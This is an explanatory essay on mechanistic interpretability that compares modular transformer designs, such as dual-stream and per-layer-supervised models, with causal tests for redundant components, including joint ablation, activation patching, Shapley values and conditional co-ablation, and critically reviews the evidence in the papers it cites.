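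Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved some of a model's heads and neurons instead of adding modules. During training, examples of the target subject updated only the reserved parts, and examples known to be about other subjects ran with those parts set to zero. They used this method to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, which slowed its general learning by 6%. Restoring the original performance took 92 million tokens of further training on biology, compared with 13 million after a standard method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model. Relearning should have been much faster if the rest of the network had held a nearly complete backup.

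*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the same principle to a mixture of experts by letting only designated experts learn from hazardous text and switching those experts off for general text.

These networks tolerate the loss of a module because their training included steps with that module disabled. This is similar to dropout, except that the engineer chooses which part to disable. The protection may not extend to a failure inside the core. The methods can isolate only functions for which someone has labelled the data, and they do not explain how a module works.

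### Two streams instead of one

Clayton Kerce and Alexis Fox, both at Georgia Tech, want separation that researchers can see in functions nobody labelled. (Weight-sparse transformers, in which most connections are zero, are another attempt at this.) Their main proposal, from *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026), is to split the residual stream $x$ into two parts, $x = x_t + x_e$. The token stream $x_t$ starts as the numbers that represent the input tokens, and the context stream $x_e$ starts at zero. In each layer, the attention heads write only to the token stream and the neurons write only to the context stream:

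$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + \text{Attn}(x,\, x_t), \qquad x_e \leftarrow x_e + \text{FFN}(x).$$

Here FFN is the feed-forward part of the layer, which contains the neurons. Both kinds of component still read the combined stream.

A stricter version keeps the token stream fixed after the input and sends every update to the context stream. A head then uses the combined stream to decide which tokens to attend to, but copies only from the token stream. This makes its behaviour easier to interpret, because it can only copy information about the token itself. In a standard transformer, a head that attends to "Mary" may be copying something that an earlier layer stored there, which might have little to do with Mary.

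The other restriction concerns mixing between heads. The weights that prepare what heads copy and combine what they produce normally let every number in one head affect every number in another, which Kerce and Fox call dense mixing. Under independent mixing, each head keeps to its own numbers. Their recommended compromise, Kronecker mixing, allows one adjustable weight for each pair of heads:

$$y_k = \sum_{h} W_{kh}\,x_h.$$

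With eight heads of 64 numbers each, a dense set of weights has 262,144 entries, an independent set has 32,768 and a Kronecker set has 64, few enough to read in a table. Unlike independent mixing, Kronecker mixing can pass information between heads but can't mix the numbers within a head. It therefore isn't strictly between independent and dense mixing, where Kerce and Fox place it.

These restrictions still allow backups, because later components read the combined stream. Kerce and Fox found that removing the token stream raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) by 36%, while removing the context stream raised it by 9.5%. They took this to confirm that the streams have separate functions. The result shows that both streams matter, but it is not a double dissociation.

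### A prediction from every layer

Kerce added per-layer supervision to this design. Ordinary training scores only the prediction that comes out of the last layer. Per-layer supervision also converts the stream after each earlier layer into a prediction and scores that. For a model with $L$ layers, numbered from 0, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}\big(z^{(L-1)}, y\big) + \lambda \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-2} w_\ell\,\text{CE}\big(z^{(\ell)}, y\big), \qquad w_\ell = \frac{\ell+1}{L},$$

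where $z^{(\ell)}$ is the prediction after layer $\ell$, $y$ is the correct next token and CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the correct token a low probability. Kerce set $\lambda$ to 0.1 and used six layers, so the weights $w_\ell$ rise from 1/6 to 5/6. After multiplication by $\lambda$ they add up to 0.25, which means that the five early predictions together count a quarter as much as the final one.

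Kerce reasons that this pressure forces each layer to make progress of its own, and that without it layers can leave work to later ones and several may end up doing similar things. But training five more layers to make the same prediction might instead lead them to learn overlapping ways of making it.

The experiment has a well-chosen control, a model with the same frozen token stream, data and training settings but no per-layer supervision. Both models have six heads per layer, each with a gate that can turn it down, and both were trained on grade-school teaching material. By the end of the second layer, 26% of the supervised model's predictions had settled on their final answer, compared with 5% of the control's. This is weaker evidence of a different internal organization than it looks, because only the supervised model was trained to make its early layers readable as predictions. The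 control may have had the same information in another form.

Kerce then zeroed pairs of heads in the last layer. Attention patterns had suggested that one pair, the "entity" heads, tracked mentions of people and things, and another, the "anchor" heads, grammatical landmarks. The three tasks were keeping a word's capitalization, matching pronouns to gender, and resolving pronouns in Winograd sentences, where only general knowledge settles what the pronoun refers to. The effects are changes in the probability of the correct answer, so a negative number means the heads had been helping.

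| Task | Cases | Heads removed | With per-layer supervision | Control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalization | 8 | Entity | −11.4% | −2.1% | 5.4 |
| Gender | 16 | Anchor | −2.0% | −0.3% | 6.7 |
| Winograd | 50 | Entity | +1.15% | +0.05% | 23 |

Kerce concludes that per-layer supervision makes the effects of ablation 5 to 23 times larger and exposes modularity that standard training hides.

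### Eight cases, and heads with the same number

The 23-fold ratio is the least reliable of these results. The 95% confidence interval for the Winograd effect runs from −0.38% to 3.12% in the supervised model and from −0.12% to 0.23% in the control. Both include zero, so the experiment did not establish that removing the heads had any average effect in either model. The ratio divides the supervised model's estimated effect by the control's, which is even closer to zero, so sampling error could produce almost any ratio.

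The other two tasks are very small, and the paper gives inconsistent figures for one of them, capitalization. It reports effects of −11.4% with supervision and −2.1% in the control, but a heatmap of the same experiments shows −2.7% and −0.7%. The two sets of figures may measure different quantities. Kerce describes the 11.4% as a loss of accuracy, but accuracy on eight cases can change only in steps of 12.5 points, so the figure must be an average of something else. The effect is larger in the supervised model in both sets, by a factor of 5.4 in the first and about 4 in the heatmap.

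The heatmap shows a bigger problem with the gender result. Removing the control's entity heads lowered its gender score by 3.3%, a larger drop than removing either pair of heads caused in the supervised model on any task in the heatmap, so the control did not simply absorb the damage. The table compares the anchor heads in both models, but the control seems to rely more on its entity heads for gender. The control is more sensitive than the supervised model when we compare the pair that matters most for gender in each.

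Kerce presents this as evidence that functions are entangled in the control, and that may be right. But it also shows that comparing heads by position can mislead, because the fifth head of one model need not do the same job as the fifth head of another. In a companion paper, *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence* (Kerce and Fox, 2026), the best head for matching pronouns to nouns in a two-stream model picked the right noun 48.3% of the time. The head in the same position in a standard transformer was right 6.9% of the time, but another head in that transformer was right 46.9% of the time.

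The heads' position in the last layer also leaves little of the network to compensate for their loss, since only that layer's neurons and the final output step come after them. The small effects in the control may mean that the network compensated for the lost heads (the "Hydra effect" that Kerce invokes), or just that those heads did little in the first place.

Kerce puts more weight on how much the effects varied. Across the 50 Winograd sentences, the standard deviation was 6.32% in the supervised model and 0.63% in the control, which Kerce calls the signature of modularity. A tenfold difference across 50 sentences is unlikely to be chance, although a few sentences with large gains may account for much of it. A modular network would show such a spread because its predictions depend on the removed heads for some sentences and not for others, but a fragile network would also show it, because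 any disturbance would shift its predictions unpredictably.

Those two possibilities should produce different results. In a modular network, a researcher should be able to name the affected sentences in advance, and removing random heads should have less effect. Kerce writes that features of the model's internal activity predict which tokens are sensitive, but gives no measure of how well. The best evidence of control also comes from eight cases. Scaling the entity heads from zero to 1.5 times their normal strength changed capitalization smoothly, over a range about four times as wide as in the control.

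The experiment also compares only one model of each kind. As He and colleagues found, the random starting point alone can change how many heads a task depends on, so the gap between these two models could be partly luck. Training each kind several times, and identifying the important heads separately in every run, would resolve much of this uncertainty and would take little compute because the models are tiny. Even then, the experiment would test only how well the models tolerate missing heads.

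### What the separation cost

Kerce does not report how well the supervised model predicts text, so the effect of per-layer supervision on prediction is unknown. Kerce and Fox do report the effect of restricted mixing. Validation loss, measured on text kept out of training, was 2.42 with dense mixing, 2.48 with Kronecker mixing in the attention heads and 2.62 with independent mixing throughout. They describe these increases as 2.5% and about 8%. Because loss is a logarithm, such percentages make the increases look small. Perplexity, which is $e^{\text{loss}}$, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. It rises by 6% with Kronecker mixing and 22% with full independence.

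These figures also exclude the increase in loss from having two streams, because the dense model in the comparison already had them. In a separate comparison, the loss was 2.58 with a single stream and 2.66 with a frozen token stream, about 3% higher.

The companion paper introduces the Late Fusion Architecture, which has a frozen token stream and attention heads that mix independently, and combines its two streams only at the output to make a prediction. Kerce and Fox compared it with a baseline standard transformer and with an over-constrained model that also divided the neurons into separate channels. They trained all three on simple children's stories. The losses were 1.81 for the standard model, 1.91 for Late Fusion and 2.10 for the over-constrained model.

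However, the models differed in size because restricting the mixing removes weights. The standard transformer had 22.2 million parameters, Late Fusion 18.5 million and the over-constrained model 13.4 million. Smaller models usually predict less well, so some of the increase in loss probably comes from size. A fairer test would widen the restricted models until the parameter counts matched. Freezing the token stream seems to add little loss by itself, since a fourth model with a frozen stream, dense mixing and 21.2 million parameters had a loss of 1.84.

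More separation sometimes came with better predictions. When Kerce and Fox divided a model of fixed width into 16 heads instead of 4, the loss fell from 2.86 to 2.80 and the heads' attention patterns became much less alike. Different attention patterns are only weak evidence that the heads have different functions, and ablations would be needed to establish that they do.

### Removing the heads that track position

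The Late Fusion study also measured off-target damage. Kerce and Fox wrote pairs of prompts in which Tim sees a key and a box, in either order, and then uses "it". The key is the more natural thing to use. Some heads attended to it much more in one order than in the other, and the study calls these recency heads. If a model handles position and meaning separately, suppressing the recency heads should hardly affect its preference for the key. They measured this preference as the average attention to the sensible noun minus the average attention to the other, and the damage as Cohen's $d$, the change in the average divided by the typical spread:

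$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{suppressed}} - \mu_{\text{intact}}}{\sigma}.$$

Late Fusion scored −0.158, the standard transformer −0.298, and the over-constrained model −0.672. The abstract attributes the last score to "entangled baselines", although the over-constrained model has the most separation built into it. Late Fusion therefore suffered about half as much off-target damage as the standard transformer and about a quarter as much as the over-constrained model.

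Even that advantage is uncertain. Late Fusion's preference for the sensible noun was tiny to begin with, and it fell 86%, from 0.0058 to 0.0008. The over-constrained model's preference fell 66%, from 0.0201 to 0.0068, which is still larger than Late Fusion's was before the intervention. Late Fusion has the smaller $d$ partly because its scores were more scattered.

The recency heads are not a separate mechanism for position, either. Late Fusion's best head for matching pronouns to nouns has the second-highest position-dependence score of all 36 heads in the study's appendix, so suppressing the recency heads suppressed that head too. However, suppressing only the most position-dependent head slightly increased Late Fusion's preference for the sensible noun, while the same intervention clearly reduced the standard transformer's.

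Kerce and Fox, like Kerce, propose that specialized computation provides "interpretability through isolation" but makes a model less robust. If this were a simple trade-off, each step towards isolation should make a model easier to take apart and less robust. The recency experiment does not fit the prediction that models become easier to take apart, because off-target damage was lowest with partial separation and highest with the most separation.

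The one robustness test in these papers does not fit the second half. Kerce and Fox multiplied the scores that determine attention by 16, which forces each head to concentrate almost entirely on one token. The loss rose by 20% with dense mixing, 16% with Kronecker mixing and 27% with independent attention. Kronecker mixing was the most robust, although it is more restricted than dense mixing. They suggest that its heads can correct one another's errors through the table of weights. They could test this by setting the cross-head weights to zero. Isolation cannot be the only source of fragility, because the loss also rose by 27% in a dense model with gated heads.

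The independent-attention model in that test has essentially the same design as Late Fusion. This design therefore had the least off-target damage in one experiment but was among the least robust in the other, so which design looks best depends on the kind of disturbance.

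## The case for better causal tests instead of a different network

Kerce and Fox redesigned the transformer because redundancy hides what its components do. But redundancy mainly interferes with one experiment, in which a researcher removes a single component and watches the output. Other experiments on the same network can reveal causes that single removals miss. If those experiments work well enough, a network can keep its redundancy and still be understandable, and researchers can study models that people already use.

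### Two copies and an "or"

The smallest redundant network has one input, two components that copy it, and an output that is on when either copy is on:

$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \lor B.$$

Suppose $X = 1$, so everything is on. If a researcher sets only $A$ to zero, $B$ keeps $Y$ on, and if she sets only $B$ to zero, $A$ keeps $Y$ on. These two tests would suggest that neither component matters. But setting both to zero turns $Y$ off, which shows that $Y$ needs at least one of them.

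Searching for the smallest circuit that reproduces the output has a different problem. The paths through $A$ and $B$ each reproduce it perfectly, so two minimal circuits fit equally well. An automated search that discards any component whose removal makes no difference will keep whichever one it tests last. If it tests $A$ first, it discards $A$, and $B$ then becomes indispensable. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe this dependence on search order in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They also prove that the smallest circuit that reproduces a model's output needs only one connection from each "or" gate, so a search that rewards small circuits favors leaving out the backups.

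Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit instead. Start with every component removed, put them back in random order, and record how much the output rises when each one returns. In the "or" network, the first copy to return adds 1 and the other adds nothing. Each copy comes first half the time, so

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Neuroscientists use the same calculation on combinations of lesions, so that a brain region still gets credit when another region can substitute for it. They call this multi-perturbation Shapley analysis. Gong and colleagues cite a counterpart for artificial networks, Neuron Shapley, which averages a component's effect over many combinations of other components.

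Equal credit says little about structure, however. If $Y$ is on only when both copies are on (an "and" gate), the first copy to return adds nothing and the last adds 1, so each again gets a half. The same is true of an adder, where $Y = (A+B)/2$. Removals and restorations tell the three apart:

| Gate | Damage from removing A | Damage from removing both | Gain from restoring A alone | Shapley value of A | Joint damage minus the sum |
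|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Or" | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | +1 |
| "And" | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | −1 |
| Adder | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

Shapley values also take a lot of computation in real networks. GPT-2 small's 144 heads have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets, so researchers have to sample them. The average gives equal weight to every stage of the rebuilding, so half of it comes from networks that are missing at least half of their heads. What a head does in such a badly damaged network may have little to do with what it does in the intact one.

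### Taking out and putting back

To restore a component, a researcher runs the network on a corrupted input that doesn't produce the behaviour, then replaces that component's output with its output from the clean input. In the small network, $X = 0$ turns everything off, and setting either $A$ or $B$ alone back to 1 is enough to turn $Y$ on. Restoring components one at a time therefore reveals both sides of an "or" gate, which removing them one at a time would miss.

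With "and" gates, by contrast, removal reveals components that restoration can miss. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the two words together. Removing the output of either one breaks the completion. But restoring the head's output in a prompt of random words does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing. Removal tests whether a component is necessary and restoration tests whether it is sufficient, but only for the chosen prompts.

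Chen and colleagues combined the two experiments to classify the connections in GPT-2 small. A connection that matters only when removed belongs to an "and" gate, one that matters only when restored belongs to an "or" gate, and one that matters in both cases belongs to an adder. In the circuit for the drink sentence, almost all the connections entering an "or" gate came from components with the same function, while those entering an "and" gate usually came from components with different functions. We would expect this pattern if the "or" gates join backups.

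The classification depends on how large an effect the researcher requires before counting a connection as important. If small effects counted in the removal experiment but only large ones counted in the restoration experiment, adders would look like "and" gates. Chen and colleagues handled this by taking equal numbers of connections from both experiments, which is reasonable but arbitrary. The proportions of the three gates also changed with the search method, so the number of "or" gates doesn't measure how redundant the model is.

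In a real head, removal and restoration can give very different results. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports both tests for the main name-mover head in GPT-2 small. Removing the head lowered the logit difference by 0.294, while restoring it in a corrupted prompt raised the difference by 2.575. The head ranks twelfth of 144 by removal and first by restoration.

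The explanation takes four runs of the model. Write $Y(r, m)$ for the output when the rest of the network runs on input $r$ and the component takes its value from input $m$, with $c$ for the clean input and $k$ for the corrupted one. Then

$$\text{removal} = Y(c,c) - Y(c,k), \qquad \text{restoration} = Y(k,c) - Y(k,k).$$

The effects of removal and restoration are equal if the component's effect simply adds to everything else. Any gap between them is an interaction, meaning the component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing. Removal minus restoration is −1 for a copy in an "or" gate and +1 for one in an "and" gate. It is −2.28 for the name mover head, which therefore behaves much more like a copy in an "or" gate.

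Restoration misses some heads that removal finds. Nine heads help the model notice that a name occurs twice. Removal ranks all nine among the top 26 heads, but restoration ranks only one of them that high, because they work through other heads that have nothing to act on in the corrupted prompt. A researcher who replaced removal with restoration would find more of the backups but miss the early part of the circuit.

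The choice of prompts can hide the disagreement between removal and restoration. When the clean and corrupted prompts differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural, the two methods' rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.996. With unrelated names in the drink sentence, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. Artificial benchmarks can hide the problem too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 small transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs to test circuit-finding methods, and 99 of them had essentially no interactions. A method could do very well on those networks and still fail on any network with backups.

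### Rocks, fires and frozen backups

In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed that one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second, which is the idea behind single ablations. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard counterexample to show what this test misses in neural networks. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. By Lewis's test, the breaking depended on neither throw. This is called overdetermination. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, it is called preemption.

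Mueller classes backup heads as preemption and says that ordinary ablation would reveal the head that normally performs the task but not its backup. This is true only if the backup is imperfect, because otherwise removing the first head would change nothing, just as the bottle still breaks without Suzy. Backups do seem to be imperfect. Heimersheim and Nanda point to *The Hydra Effect*, where compensation restored about 70% of a component's contribution, leaving about 30% for an ablation to detect.

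Lewis tried to deal with preemption by letting causes work through chains of dependence, but chains create their own problems. For example, if a boulder rolls towards a hiker who ducks and survives, the ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Likewise, testing every link in a circuit separately does not establish that the first component affects the output.

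*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) allows an effect's dependence on a cause to be tested under a contingency, a supposed change to something else. Suppose two fires approach a house, and fire A burns it down before fire B arrives. The house would have burned down even without fire A, but if nobody had started fire B, the burning would have depended on fire A. The same reasoning would make fire B a cause as well, so the definition allows only contingencies that leave the active causal processes unchanged. Joint ablation uses the same kind of supposition, since it tests what $A$ does when $B$ is absent.

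*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) explains that Halpern later changed the definition so that anything held fixed must keep its actual value. In the "or" network, changing $A$ has no effect while $B$ is held at its actual value of 1, so only the pair counts as a cause. In the preemption case, Billy's rock actually misses. If we hold that fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw was the cause.

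This version corresponds to freezing a network's backups at the outputs they had in the intact model, then removing the heads they back up. Gong and colleagues ran this experiment in GPT-2 small. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28, and freezing the eight backups lowered it by a further 0.57, so removing the name movers did about three times as much damage when those backups could not respond.

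It is uncertain how often such cases arise. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet found simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of several components usually add up, so ablating any one of them has a detectable effect. But Mueller also disagrees that researchers can tolerate missing a few components. If models store some kinds of function more redundantly than others, single ablations will miss those kinds most often, and the resulting account of the model will be biased as well as incomplete.

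### How large the search becomes

Joint ablation is difficult because researchers have to know which components to remove together. Suppose each copy of a function fails independently with probability 0.05. A function with one copy is lost 5% of the time, one with two copies 0.25% of the time, and one with three copies 0.0125% of the time. The two extra copies make the function 400 times less likely to fail, but they also mean that a researcher who removes components at random at the same rate will see it fail, on average, once in 8,000 trials instead of once in 20.

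A systematic search is quick when both the model and the groups of heads are small. Gong and colleagues report that scanning GPT-2 small's 144 heads took 2.9 seconds on one graphics processor. At that speed, testing all 487,344 groups of three heads would take less than three hours. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and about 178 million such groups, which would take roughly a year at the speed they measured for that model. Larger groups are impractical even in GPT-2 small, where the three name movers and eight backups form one of more than nine quadrillion possible groups of eleven.

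Blind searches also produce false alarms. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study that appeared to find emotional responses in a dead salmon because the researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of tests. If no triple in GPT-2 small had a real interaction, testing them all at the usual 5% level would still flag about 24,000. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a network with randomized weights to measure how many false findings it produces.

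### Remove the known heads, then test the others again

Conditional co-ablation avoids most of the search by starting from what the researcher already knows. Gong and colleagues begin with a primary set $S$, such as the three name movers, and ask which other components become more important once $S$ is gone. They remove each candidate $u$ twice, from the intact model and from the model without $S$. If $z_M$ is the model's full list of output scores after removing the set $M$, the candidate's score is

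$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change as its variance across all possible next tokens, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. A shift that moves every token's score equally counts as zero because it wouldn't affect the model's predictions. The subtraction removes any importance the candidate already had. A head scores about zero if it is irrelevant or matters equally in both conditions, while a backup scores high.

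GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Excluding the three name movers leaves 141 candidates, so the method needs 283 runs over the prompts in addition to one ordinary run.

The second removal is necessary because of a non-identifiability result, meaning a proof that certain evidence fits more than one explanation. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is absent, and suppose the output depends on

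$$q + (1-q)\,b,$$

where $b$ is the activity of a backup. Another component, $n$, is equally active but does not appear in the formula. While $q = 1$, removing $b$ changes nothing, and a small change to $b$ changes nothing either. Both are also true of $n$. No score calculated from each component's own activity, gradient and removal effect in the intact model can tell the backup from the irrelevant component. Once $q = 0$, the output depends entirely on $b$. When every quantity is 0 or 1, this formula is an "or" gate.

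The proof covers only perfectly dormant backups and only evidence about one component at a time. Real backups can be detected from other evidence. Gong and colleagues found that simply looking for heads that tend to be active along with the name movers identified the backups almost as well as their own method.

They also worked out exactly what the second removal measures. Write $\delta_M = z_\emptyset - z_M$ for the total change from removing $M$. The interaction of two components is whatever their joint removal does beyond the separate removals,

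$$I_{\{u,s\}} = \delta_{\{u,s\}} - \delta_{\{u\}} - \delta_{\{s\}},$$

and larger groups have similar terms for what their subsets do not explain. The effect of removing $u$ once $S$ has gone is then

$$\delta_{u|S} = \delta_{\{u\}} + \sum_{s} I_{\{u,s\}} + \sum_{s,s'} I_{\{u,s,s'\}} + \cdots$$

With three name movers, each candidate has seven interaction terms. Conditional co-ablation measures their total without estimating any of them separately. However, terms with opposite signs can cancel, so a component with strong interactions might still get a low score.

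### How well it finds the backups

Gong and colleagues scored the methods against the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. Conditional co-ablation reached an AUC of 0.941, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. The best established method that uses only the intact model reached 0.665. Measuring importance after the removal, without subtracting the earlier importance, gave 0.758, so the subtraction accounts for much of the improvement.

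The best control replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads at similar depths whose removal did similar damage. The AUC then fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing, so the method responds to the loss of the name movers in particular and not just to damage in general.

But an AUC can look impressive when the target is rare, and only four of the eight highest-ranked heads were on the list of backups. It is hard to judge whether the other four are mistakes, because the list itself is questionable. Wang and colleagues chose heads by their direct effect after the name movers were removed, without requiring that effect to have grown. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the name movers by substituting outputs from a corrupted prompt, three of the listed backups had about the same effect as before, so a method that detects growth should miss them. A fourth grew from 0.05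 to 0.31, and a fifth switched from hurting the right answer to helping it.

Gong and colleagues then tested whether the chosen heads complete the circuit. They measured how differently the circuit and the full model respond to losing the name movers, and called this difference incompleteness. Adding the eight highest-ranked heads reduced it from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50. The method without the subtraction did even better, at 0.18, but only one of its top eight heads was a listed backup, so a low score evidently doesn't require finding the right heads.

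Another comparison was less favourable than they suggest. They removed the name movers together with the eight chosen heads and compared the result with that of removing the listed backups, which lowers the logit difference by 1.30. The two results differed by 0.99 on average. They call this a close match, but the difference was 1.24 when eight random heads replaced the chosen ones.

The evidence from other models is encouraging but weaker. In eight of them, Gong and colleagues removed the heads that continue repeated sequences, then removed more heads chosen by their method. This always did more damage than choosing the additional heads at random. On average, though, a gradient method that used only the intact model did slightly better. Across several mechanisms in GPT-2 small, the scores had an average correlation of only 0.12 with how much repair each head did.

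The main limitation of conditional co-ablation is that the researcher must supply the primary set. She does not need a complete list, since one of the three name movers is enough to get an AUC of 0.94, but she does need at least one correct component. Gong and colleagues leave finding the primary set as a separate problem. Restoration might help, since it ranks the main name mover first while removal ranks it twelfth. She could restore heads one at a time to find the primary ones, then use conditional co-ablation to find their backups. This would still work better for functions with at least one component that stands out.

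### More than the sum, and less

Joint removals are informative even without a complete search. Removing GPT-2 small's name movers and backups together did 1.9 times the summed damage of removing them separately, which is the pattern of an "or" gate. Each separate removal looks harmless because another component compensates, and the harm appears only when that component is removed too. Removing a random group of the same size did roughly the damage that its separate removals predicted, so the excess isn't just a consequence of removing eleven heads at once.

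If removing two components together does less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone, their effects overlap. In the simplest case, two attention heads form a chain. Removing either one breaks the chain, and removing the other as well does no further damage, so the joint damage is half the sum. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found joint damage below the sum in all 36 pairs they tested, each made up of a head that detects the repeated name and a head that passes on that signal.

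The two patterns are easy to confuse because people use the word "redundancy" for both. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed features from Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, and measured the effects on features in a later layer. The features were patterns of activity that an auxiliary network had extracted from the model. Removing a pair from the same biological pathway typically had 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects. For groups of three, the ratio was 0.59. If all the features had equal effects, removing the second would add about 48% of the effect it has alone, and removing the third about 29%.

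Kendiukhov calls this massive redundancy. Related features do affect many of the same things, but this is not evidence that they back each other up. If they did, their joint effect should exceed the sum of their separate effects, and it did so in only 7 of 5,000 measurements. The features could still have backups outside the tested groups. The low ratios may also be partly due to the measure, which divides each change by the spread of the data. Effect sizes calculated this way need not add up even when the underlying changes do.

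Interactions can also involve heads whose effect reverses when other heads are removed. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by 3.68. When they removed only the 26 heads in the circuit, it fell by 4.75. The other 118 heads raised the logit difference by 1.44 in favour of the right name while the circuit was intact, but lowered it by 1.08 once the circuit was removed. This reversal, rather than backup or simple overlap, makes the damage from removing both groups less than the sum of the damage from removing each alone.

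### One mechanism, many circuits

If a network contains "or" gates, there may be no single circuit behind a behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit equally well. In underspecification, the data are insufficient to decide between them, and it helps to restrict what counts as an acceptable explanation. In overdetermination, the network has several sufficient causes, and the remedy is a richer set of interventions. Insisting on the smallest circuit is the kind of restriction that helps with underspecification, but it hides one of the causes when applied to an "or" gate.

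Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that their search for copying circuits was sampling from a family of interchangeable circuits. The search found different circuits for common and rare tokens, which a researcher might easily take as a sign of two mechanisms, but repeated searches on tokens of the same frequency also produced different circuits. In every model above the smallest size, the connections shared by most frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

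A failure to find separate mechanisms could mean that the tests were too weak, so six small transformers were trained on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy from the prompt, and the other meant it should answer from memory. Ablations confirmed that the models used different groups of components for the two rules, and the procedure that had found no separate mechanisms in the copying task found them here. This makes the negative result much more convincing, although separate mechanisms could still exist at a finer level, such as features within a component.

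They suggest repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. This removes noise, but it can also remove redundancy. Suppose a function has three interchangeable copies and each of three searches keeps one at random. In two cases out of nine, the searches choose three different copies, so none appears in most runs and the final circuit omits the function. Keeping every connection that appears in any run would avoid this but let in more noise. Joint ablations could then separate the real alternatives from the noise.

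All these methods work best when the network already has some internal organization. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that GPT-2 small's heads for the drink sentence fall into groups with distinct functions, and that interactions would be hard to interpret if the functions were more diffuse. Gong and colleagues could check their method against known backups only in this circuit. Better tests therefore reduce the need for modular designs but may not eliminate it.

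They could also help evaluate those designs, for example by showing whether other heads in Kerce's control model compensated for the removed ones. If there are backups, conditional co-ablation should identify heads that become more important after the removal, and removing both sets together should do more damage than the sum of removing each alone. If the heads removed first did little, the damage should not exceed that sum.

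## What happens inside a language model when a component is removed

Joint removals can reveal that a network compensated for a missing head, which can happen in two different ways. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right answer's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.3. A backup component may have started supplying the other 0.7. Alternatively, another component may have been subtracting 0.7 in response to the head's output, and stopped when that output disappeared. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call the second case anti-erasure, because removing the head also stops the erasure of part of its contribution.

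When a component is removed, the model's score can drop by the same amount whether a backup component takes over its work or a component that had been opposing it weakens. Only the backup is redundancy. An opposing component that weakens can restore only the amount it had been subtracting from the score.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) came across compensation while trying to automate ablation studies of Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model from DeepMind. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the score of the model's preferred next token. Its total effect is how far that score moves when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output from another prompt and let the later layers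 recompute.

They expected the total effect of removing a layer to be at least as large as the direct effect, because later layers also lose the input they would have received from it. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller.

In one example from "The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023), attention layer 20 contributed more than before when attention layer 18 was disabled. The effect is named after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. The other attention layers hardly changed, but many of the later layers of neurons, which had been lowering the preferred token's score, now lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where the effects were strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

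Both kinds of compensation were present from the start, in proportions that changed with depth. The response followed the lost contribution most closely when the removal was at layer 23, where the relationship explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the response there came from counterweights, neurons that had been opposing the removed component and did so less once it was gone, so the study's clearest statistical evidence is mostly evidence of this kind of compensation.

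### A head that suppresses repetition

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) traced this sort of opposition to a single attention head in GPT-2 small, L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10). It is one of the two heads that lower the right answer's score in the drink sentence. This behavior makes more sense on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict another "love". L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, making "war" more likely.

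McDougall and colleagues tested how much of the head's behavior copy suppression explains by deleting everything else the head does. Copy suppression alone preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions across ordinary web text.

In the drink sentence, the right answer is a name copied from earlier in the text, so L10H7 suppresses it too. When the name movers are removed, there is less copying to suppress, so the suppression weakens. The two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair that McDougall and colleagues measured on this task.

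Unlike the suppressing heads, the backup heads had no large negative effect in the intact model. When the name movers copy a name, the suppressing heads attend to that name more and the backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers therefore weakens the suppression and also lets the backup heads copy the name. Both explanations of self-repair are partly right, at least in this circuit.

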